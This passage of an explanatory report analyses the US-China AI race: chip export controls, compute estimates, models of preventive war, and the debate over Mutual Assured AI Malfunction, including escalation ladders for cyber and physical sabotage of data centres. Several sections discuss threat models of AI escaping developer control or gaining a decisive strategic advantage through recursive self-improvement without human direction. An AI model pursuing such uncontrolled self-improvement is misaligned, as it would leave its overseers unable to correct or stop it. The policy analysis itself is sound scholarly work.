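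However, the average may hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would amount to 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect to be growing. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Their estimate gives some reason to think that progress was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026, but it does little to show that this will still be true in 2027.

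Shortages of chips, data or human judgement could still stop the process. If two necessary steps each take half of the compute and AI improves only one of them, even unlimited progress on that step can at most halve the total compute needed. AI may also improve mainly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without becoming much better at less well-defined work. Such an acceleration might give a leading state far better tools for cyberattack while leaving its economic growth almost unchanged, and a rival that watched only the economy would miss the change.

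A lead in AI self-improvement research may be hard to keep. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research groups and finds that the improvements they share can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single group is. In that case, publishing improvements would help a rival, but keeping them secret might also slow the leader.

### The United States and China in late 2026

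In *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of reports last updated in November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much compute each country has. The table adds spending figures from Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House of Representatives committee in April, and figures on models from the trade publication DIGITIMES. It counts chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

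| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Estimated 2026 output of the leading chip designer, in H100 equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | DIGITIMES, April 2026 |
| Planned investment | $650 billion in 2026 (four largest cloud companies) | over $53 billion in three years (Alibaba) | Chan, April 2026 |
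| AI revenue of leading developers | OpenAI and Anthropic combined | about 10% of that (six firms) | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

Chips are China's main weakness. Huawei makes about a quarter as many as Nvidia, and each is much less powerful. In 2026 the main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory. After that, the processors become the larger problem, because Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's. Huawei partly compensates by wiring hundreds of chips into one system, and its newest chip may match Nvidia's in memory speed per dollar. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

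The gap between models is much smaller. Chan told the committee that the best Chinese models trailed the American ones by "several months or more", and TIME puts the average lag at seven months. DIGITIMES reports that models from the two countries alternate at the top of public rankings, with differences close to the margin of error. These accounts may be compatible if the rankings are based mainly on tasks that all the best models can now do.

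China has the advantage in energy. According to TIME, it has produced more than the United States every year since 2010, which would matter greatly if it obtained more chips. American developers also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Deployment is the hardest part to compare. Revenue suggests a large American lead, which can reinforce itself because revenue pays for the next generation of chips. But revenue is a poor measure of diffusion in Ding's sense, because a factory that runs a free Chinese model adds nothing to any developer's sales.

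### How much is a lag worth?

How much advantage a lag of a few months gives the leader depends on how fast the technology is improving. If the follower trails by time L and the capability doubles in time D, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). A four-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2 if capability doubles every four months, and by a factor of 4 if it doubles every two months. With TIME's seven-month lag, the factors are about 3.4 and 11. These factors apply only to the quantity that is doubling, so a model that can complete tasks twice as long does not make a country twice as powerful.

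The formula also helps show whether faster progress would favour the leader. If the follower always takes four months to copy published methods, halving the doubling time raises the leader's advantage from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. If the follower instead always has half as much compute as the leader, the factor stays at 2 and the lag shrinks to two months.

Both relationships apply to the United States and China. New AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a 72 to 10 ratio in compute corresponds to a lag of a little over two years, more than three times the lag in models. Chinese developers have evidently found ways to make up for having fewer chips of their own, including learning from published research and renting chips abroad. This may become harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have so far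 most helped the developers with the most compute.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States tries to keep its lead mainly by restricting sales of chips and the equipment used to make them. It can do this because a few companies, nearly all in the United States or allied countries, control the supply. This concentration could also help inspectors check compliance with a future agreement.

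On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips or make its own, on the grounds that such chips are important for military advantage. The bureau revised the rules a year later, and in December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory and more manufacturing equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have extended licensing to much of the world. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

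The Trump administration was less consistent about sales to China itself. In April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and that summer it allowed them again. Cao and Ji (2026) report in *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* that the Chinese government then opened a security investigation that in practice shut out the H20, and that it also kept out the more powerful H200 after Washington permitted exports.

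The H200 licences of May 2026 covered up to 750,000 chips in total. Since an H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, these chips would have nearly matched the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. But Treasury Secretary Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

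Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres multiplied in Malaysia and neighbouring countries to serve them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has more than 100 times that much computing power.

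National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the other terms. Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is American-owned and the required monthly reports are filed. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems and formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the new rule covers a foreign company that trains a model on such chips and then supplies it to a Chinese company.

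The rule will be hard to enforce because it relies on data centre operators in many countries to find out who ultimately owns their customers. It may also be vulnerable in court, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, and had asked Congress for a law giving it the power to regulate it.

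### Have the controls widened the gap?

The evidence is strongest for the controls on memory and manufacturing equipment. They restrict the two inputs that Epoch AI says limit Huawei's output, and Huawei would remain far behind even if Epoch's projections were wrong by a wide margin. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as China could make for it in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's best chip at the time performed only 60 per cent as well as an H100.

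Many finished chips have reached China despite the export controls. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. These estimates leave out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling on this scale suggests that Chinese chips were not a good enough substitute. But the controls cannot explain all of China's chip shortage in 2026, since the Chinese government was turning away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

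That refusal supports the critics' main argument that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. A government that expects its supplier to cut it off has good reason to support a domestic supplier, even an inferior one. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, announced a move to Huawei's chips in April 2026. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reports in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began in 2022, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

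The controls can therefore widen the gap this decade and narrow it in the next. If AI transforms the economy within a few years, a temporary chip shortage in China could matter a great deal. If Ding is right that diffusion takes decades, the United States may have given up its largest foreign chip market and still face a capable Chinese industry when most of the benefits arrive.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, makes a broader case against the policy. It puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. It also argues that the controls make an international agreement on AI safety impossible. That claim now looks too strong. Three days after the November rule, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans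 should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

US export controls make negotiation harder. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and The Straits Times reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. The US-China trade truce also needs renewal by 10 January 2027. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* reports that three Republican committee chairmen in Congress asked on 12 November for four export control bills to be included in the annual defence legislation. A president can relax a Commerce Department rule in exchange for Chinese concessions, but would generally need Congress to change a law. Putting the controls into law could therefore make the US lead last longer but leave the president less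 to offer in a bargain over AI, a drawback for anyone who wants the United States to negotiate while it is ahead.

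## Could an AI race lead to war, or would threats of sabotage prevent it?

An AI race could lead to war if a state believed that its rival was about to gain the power to dominate it and that an attack could still prevent this. Nuclear weapons would make all-out war ruinous, so the attack is more likely to be sabotage, which would do the attacker much less harm. Some analysts think that threats of sabotage would discourage states from racing for dominance. Others expect such threats to make war more likely.

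### War as a commitment problem

Wars destroy things both sides value, so two rivals could usually do better by agreeing on the division they expect fighting to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon identified the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to agree. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once it grows stronger. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause many such failures. A state that expects to become much weaker may then choose preventive war, fighting now because it expects to do worse by fighting later.

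Suppose that two states are in dispute over something with a total value of 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability p1 and a later war with probability p2, and war costs each side c. Fighting today is therefore worth p1 − c to it. Later, the rival could expect to get (1 − p2) − c from a war, so the most it would concede to avoid one is p2 + c. The declining state prefers war now if

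p1 − c > p2 + c

Suppose a declining state's chance of winning a war will fall from p1 = 0.5 now to p2 = 0.1 later, and each side would lose c by fighting, measured as a share of what is in dispute. If c = 0.1, war now is worth 0.4 to the declining state and the best share it could get later is 0.2, so it attacks. If c = 0.3, war now is worth 0.2 and the best later share is 0.4, so it waits. In general, it attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than 2c.

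The war at c = 0.1 leaves each state with 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 each would get from an even split that lasted. The rising state would sign that agreement today, but the declining state knows that its rival could demand more after the shift.

The speed of the shift matters because a rising state can offer generous terms while it is still weak. Suppose c = 0.1 and the rising state gave up the whole stake until the shift was complete. The declining state would then have no reason to fight if that period accounted for at least a quarter of the stake's total value over time. If AI changed the military balance within months, the rising state would have little time to offer such compensation.

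### Nuclear weapons and uncertainty

Nuclear weapons make c, the damage each side suffers in a war, very large. A side's probability of winning cannot fall by more than 1, so no shift in power can justify a war that does each side damage worth more than half of what is at stake.

Nuclear weapons also limit how far a weaker state's bargaining position can fall. In a chapter of the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon compares a conventional conflict between major powers to a wrestling match, where size and strength decide the outcome. He says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a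 tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that an AI boom would give either the United States or China only limited power to coerce the other.

That conclusion depends on nuclear forces surviving a first strike, which a very sudden advance in AI might put in doubt. It also applies mainly to large wars. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination in his definition of preventive attack. If nobody could trace such an attack, the attacker might suffer very little for it, and under the model even a modest expected decline could then make it attractive. But the victim might still work out who was responsible and retaliate harder than the attacker expected.

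A declining state has less reason to attack if it doubts that the technology will shift the balance of power. Suppose it thinks the shift will happen with probability q, and that without the shift it could keep a share of up to 0.6 (p1 + c, with c = 0.1). Waiting is then worth 0.2q + 0.6(1 − q), while war is worth 0.4, so the state attacks only if it considers the shift more likely than not. Uncertainty about who leads can also encourage waiting, because a state that may still win the race has something to lose by starting a war. But two governments that each believe the other is ahead may both consider attacking. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* warns that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

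Mueller gives two reasons why Chinese leaders might not want to attack even if they fell behind. They may plan to copy American advances and put them to better use, so destroying American laboratories would hurt their own plans. They may also doubt that Washington could control a powerful system built by a private company. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says most reports on official Chinese thinking suggest that experts in China see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of defeat.

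This could change if beliefs about AI changed. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine the variables behind such attacks. The newsletter Import AI summarised their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Explaining the technology to political leaders might therefore increase the danger, though leaders who knew nothing about it would be unprepared for a crisis. Fearon warns against basing policy on imagined capabilities. He argues that if AI might do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational course would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, by force if necessary.

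### Trading safety for speed

A race can be dangerous even if no one attacks, because precautions take time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has an ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose ability minus safety is highest wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much less a team values a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

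Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the probability of avoiding disaster, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Undercutting the leader is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value to the follower of letting the leader win, where e measures how much the follower minds losing. The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and there is an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5.

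Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more information can increase the risk. Suppose e = 1 and each team's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both abilities, the average lead is one third and the chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent. A team that knows it is behind has no reason to be careful, and the leader has to cut its precautions in response.

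Sarah Kreps is much more favourable to transparency in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have achieved. In her view, a faster race with published evaluations and visible use of compute would make misjudgement less likely, and advanced AI could later help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Her argument concerns mistakes by governments, whereas Armstrong and his colleagues modelled carelessness by developers. Publishing who is ahead could therefore make war by mistake less likely but accidents in AI development more likely.

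Some evidence suggests that AI companies have been careless. Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues, observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. In 2025, companies typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas in 2023 they sometimes held a finished model back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change, but companies also released models with faults they could easily have found.

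### Is racing rational?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, rivals have a strong incentive to attack before it is finished. A system powerful enough to defeat other states may also be too powerful for its developers to control. Even a system they could control could undermine democracy in the winning country by concentrating power among very few people.

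Suppose a state values dominance at 1, an even balance at 0.5, and defeat or disaster at 0. If its rival is holding back, it should race only if it has more than a 50 per cent chance of succeeding safely. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI and a 40 per cent chance that the rival stops it by force, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, so it would do slightly better to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to hold back. With lower risks it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In both cases, a state that expects its rival to race will also race.

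In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a related result using game models of the race. Conditions for cooperation can emerge when the models include accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that victory may not bring complete domination, and that cooperation could provide most of the benefits expected from racing. If an even balance were worth 0.9 instead of 0.5, a combined risk of just over 10 per cent would make racing against a restrained rival a mistake.

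The strongest argument for racing applies when a rival will not hold back. In Armstrong's model, a larger lead allows the winner to take more precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a US lead of one or two years would leave time to make AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. Supporters of racing may also think dominance is worth far more than parity. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that accepting a balance with China would mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic.

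Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, contrary to what many on both sides of this argument assume. He argues that biology and strategic decisions are too complex for greater intelligence to produce proportionate gains, and that factories would need years to turn new designs into products. If he is right, no single breakthrough would let one state impose its will on the others, so a trailing state would have much less reason to start a war.

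### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a much more abrupt change. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

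*Superintelligence Strategy* begins its argument with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of research would take a year. A state that controlled this process might gain a "strategic monopoly", including weapons that overcome nuclear deterrence, while losing control might endanger everyone. Rival states would therefore have reason to intervene whether or not they expected the developer to keep control.

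Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that leaders in a race would accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of AI. During the Manhattan Project, when some scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

The last premise is that states can sabotage AI projects fairly easily. Frontier developers depend on enormous data centres that are difficult to hide. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. It would not protect the data centre from hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American discussions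 in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme, as precedents for preventive thinking.

In terms of Fearon's model, MAIM is a way to keep p2 from falling. The threatened state would not have to win a war before its rival became stronger, because it could interrupt the rival's AI development.

The proposed escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supply come next, followed by wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Iran showed that such attacks are possible when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

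Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to maintain this balance deliberately. Rivals would discuss the escalation ladder in advance so that neither mistook limited sabotage for the start of a wider war. They would improve their cyberattack capabilities to make physical attacks less likely, and build large data centres far from cities. They would also stop chip smuggling to keep the means of building dangerous AI away from reckless regimes and terrorists.

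Less intuitively, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, so that AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation. Inspections would help governments distinguish a dangerous AI project from a data centre that only runs a consumer service, and rivals might eventually share off-switches.

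### Would the threat deter anyone?

In a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal. Mazarr later summarized their objections, beginning with the credibility of the threat. He wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state might also reach superintelligence before its rival acted, he wrote, and then use it to block the attack.

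Rehman and colleagues also doubted that sabotage would be a large enough penalty to deter a state. A state loses roughly as much by giving up its project as it would if a rival sabotaged it. If a completed project is worth ten times its cost, and sabotage does nothing worse than destroy it, the project is worth attempting unless sabotage succeeds more than nine times in ten.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. If protection doubled the cost in the example above, sabotage would need to succeed only eight times in ten to make the project a bad investment. A state that fortified its projects and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions to its rivals. An attacker could target the fragile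 supply chains for AI hardware instead of destroying every data centre.

This is a good answer to the claim that sabotage would achieve nothing. It is less convincing as an account of deterrence, because a state that values dominance highly enough will continue despite the delay. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps", but only the most dangerous steps on the escalation ladder remain at that point.

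### Could a rival see the danger coming?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the most detailed case that states could not track their rivals' progress well enough for threats of sabotage to work. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, which are harder to observe, may matter just as much. DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model built with much less infrastructure than comparable American systems. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly for anyone to react, and dozens of laboratories are harder to watch than one.

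Arnold worries that a government might think preparations for an ordinary cloud service are a bid for superintelligence and attack a harmless project, or that it might miss a real bid and be dominated. If it considers domination the worse outcome, it will attack on weak evidence.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that 5 per cent of large new projects are bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency correctly identifies 90 per cent of them. If it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless projects, about two thirds of its alarms will be false. A more accurate agency would raise fewer false alarms, but as long as real bids were rare, even a low error rate would produce many.

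A spy who learns how far a rival has progressed may also learn how to copy its work, so each side would have reason to tighten security and spread false information about its progress. Mazarr quotes his earlier warning with Rehman and Mueller that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous, but attribute the danger to the race itself. They argue that without MAIM, governments would still misjudge one another and would have fewer agreed ways to respond. They also say that in most projections, recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

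They are right that abandoning the doctrine would not make rival projects easier to observe. The doctrine could still make a mistaken attack more likely, because governments would have prepared plans for sabotage and come to see sabotage as legitimate. Inspections are meant to reduce this danger, but Arnold notes that the AI tools proposed for them do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

### Where would the line be?

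AI improves gradually, without a clear event like a nuclear missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney therefore expect a "salami slicing problem", in which each advance is too small to justify sabotage, even if the advances together lead to superintelligence. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could be over within days or weeks, leaving no time to act after a rival crossed the threshold for sabotage.

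Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at recursion, where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without humans, because this would clearly justify disruption. If that line turned out to be too late, inspections could help states agree on an earlier one. They also argue that deterrence does not require exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly which attacks would qualify, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

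The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because victims can see a blackout and assess it afterwards, while automation spreads through a laboratory gradually and out of sight. In 2026, Anthropic's staff were already reporting large productivity gains from their own models, though humans still directed the work. An outside observer would find it hard to tell when that human direction had become a formality.

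The same example also supports an objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. If a vague threat has protected the power grid, a similar one might protect American AI projects from Chinese sabotage. China would then have to decide whether stopping an uncertain danger was worth a small risk of nuclear war.

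### If sabotage failed or escalated

Even a successful attack might delay a project only briefly. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training to another one. Future systems may also depend less on particular facilities. Sabotage might give the trailing state time to catch up, but it could also persuade the leading state to fortify its projects and treat the rivalry as a war.

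Threatening to destroy an attacker's own AI projects may not deter the attack. Mueller observes that a state that is losing the race might accept such an exchange, since it would lose less than its rival. A more severe threat, such as a conventional strike on the attacker's territory, is less believable because carrying it out would also harm the state that made it. The attacker might also expect not to be identified. Since training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, a developer may not know whether it was attacked, and a nervous government could blame a foreign rival for an accident.

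Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on identifying the saboteur, because the prospect of losing a project to an unknown rival can by itself discourage a developer. They are right about deterring the developer, but this does not help contain the crisis after an attack, when the victim must decide whom to punish and how severely.

There is also disagreement about who would be the aggressor. Governments generally consider AI training legitimate and missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja think these norms will change once national security officials understand the stakes. In their view, pursuing total dominance is itself coercive and could count as an act of war, and sabotaging the attempt would be self-defence. They compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter those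 efforts, whereas the United States and China both have them.

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge a further danger from states with weak AI programmes. A country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. So even if the United States and China found a sabotage doctrine tolerable, a third nuclear power could still have reason to fight.

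### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The main part of the strategy is resilience, which means governments would disperse and protect AI facilities, keep backups, strengthen cybersecurity and prepare society to function during serious disruption.

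Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to discourage conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting its technical progress.

Mueller's chapter describes the drawbacks of this approach. Governments have to pay for protection in advance, precautions can slow research, and an AI industry has so many vulnerable points that an attacker can look for the weakest. Mueller therefore also considers preventing attacks through punishment and reassurance. Reassurance means making peace more attractive, for example by increasing transparency or sharing technology. It matters because desperate states sometimes start wars they are likely to lose, as Japan did in 1941.

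Proponents of MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium both appeal to nuclear history, but they give opposite advice about protecting data centres. During the Cold War, stability required the superpowers to protect their retaliatory weapons while leaving their cities exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues effectively treat data centres like cities, whose vulnerability restrains their owner. Mazarr sees them as more like missiles, which a rival is tempted to strike if they are left vulnerable. The better comparison depends on what the data centres can produce. If a protected project could overcome another state's nuclear deterrent, protecting it would be threatening. If it could only make its owner somewhat richer and stronger each year, protection would remove a temptation to attack without creating much danger.

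Mazarr's strategy works best if AI progress is gradual, as he forecasts. If power shifted suddenly, resilience would make sabotage less effective but leave the trailing state just as afraid of domination, and that state might then consider a larger attack. Mazarr recognises that perceptions could defeat his plan, and that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. But the balance of capabilities he recommends could reduce this danger, because neither side would expect a sudden loss of power. The security dilemma could make that balance difficult to maintain.

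### Could sabotage prepare the way for an agreement?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to negotiate. A state that wanted to avoid an attack could open its projects to inspection, which would give its rival better information than spying could. The rival could still disrupt those projects if the state broke the agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept voluntary limits without such a means of enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues ultimately hope for a slow intelligence recursion under international supervision, with very little tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

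A rising state cannot credibly promise to be generous to its rival once the rival is powerless. The threat of sabotage addresses part of this commitment problem. While the rival can still interrupt the state's rise, the promise is easier to believe, because breaking it early would put the whole project at risk. A joint laboratory would address the problem differently, by giving both states access to the technology at the same time.

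Domestic politics could prevent such a bargain. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents in the United States to describe negotiations under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail. The threats might also convince each government that the other is preparing for war, which would make officials less willing to admit inspectors. Mazarr's mutual promise not to attack is easier to defend politically and could come first, but it gives neither side a way to enforce a later limit on development.

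As a practical compromise, the two governments could begin by promising not to attack projects that both sides can inspect. This would protect ordinary data centres but leave secret or fortified projects as possible targets. It would preserve some of the leverage that Hendrycks and Khoja want, but the governments would still have to agree on which projects need inspection. They would also have to act while sabotage was still possible, because a state whose projects were safe from sabotage would have less reason to accept limits.

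## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. In 2024 they declared that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the US government, they also agreed in November 2026 that humans must be involved in major military operations. They have signed no treaty on AI, and neither has accepted a limit on what its developers may build.

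### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would start talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Fudan University's account, which mentions no commitments, they discussed AI's risks, its global governance and each side's concerns.

The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. China's science ministry and its agencies for economic planning, internet regulation and industry took part in supporting roles. Geopolitechs thinks China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks,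 while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. A government that uses talks mainly to steady a relationship may suspend them when relations worsen, which is when a warning channel is most useful. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Fudan University notes that many observers took this as a sign that the AI dialogue could extend to strategic questions. But after Trump returned to office in early 2025, the planned second round never reached the agenda, and the dialogue stopped.

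### Busan and Beijing, October 2025 to May 2026

Trump and Xi dealt with the materials and equipment needed for AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. According to Triolo, writing in the DigiChina forum, they pledged that neither side would take steps the other viewed as major escalations, especially through American controls on semiconductors and Chinese controls on rare earths. This wording lets the country that objects decide what counts as an escalation. Triolo thought the central purpose of the Beijing summit in May 2026 was to reaffirm the pledge, but that this did not appear to happen.

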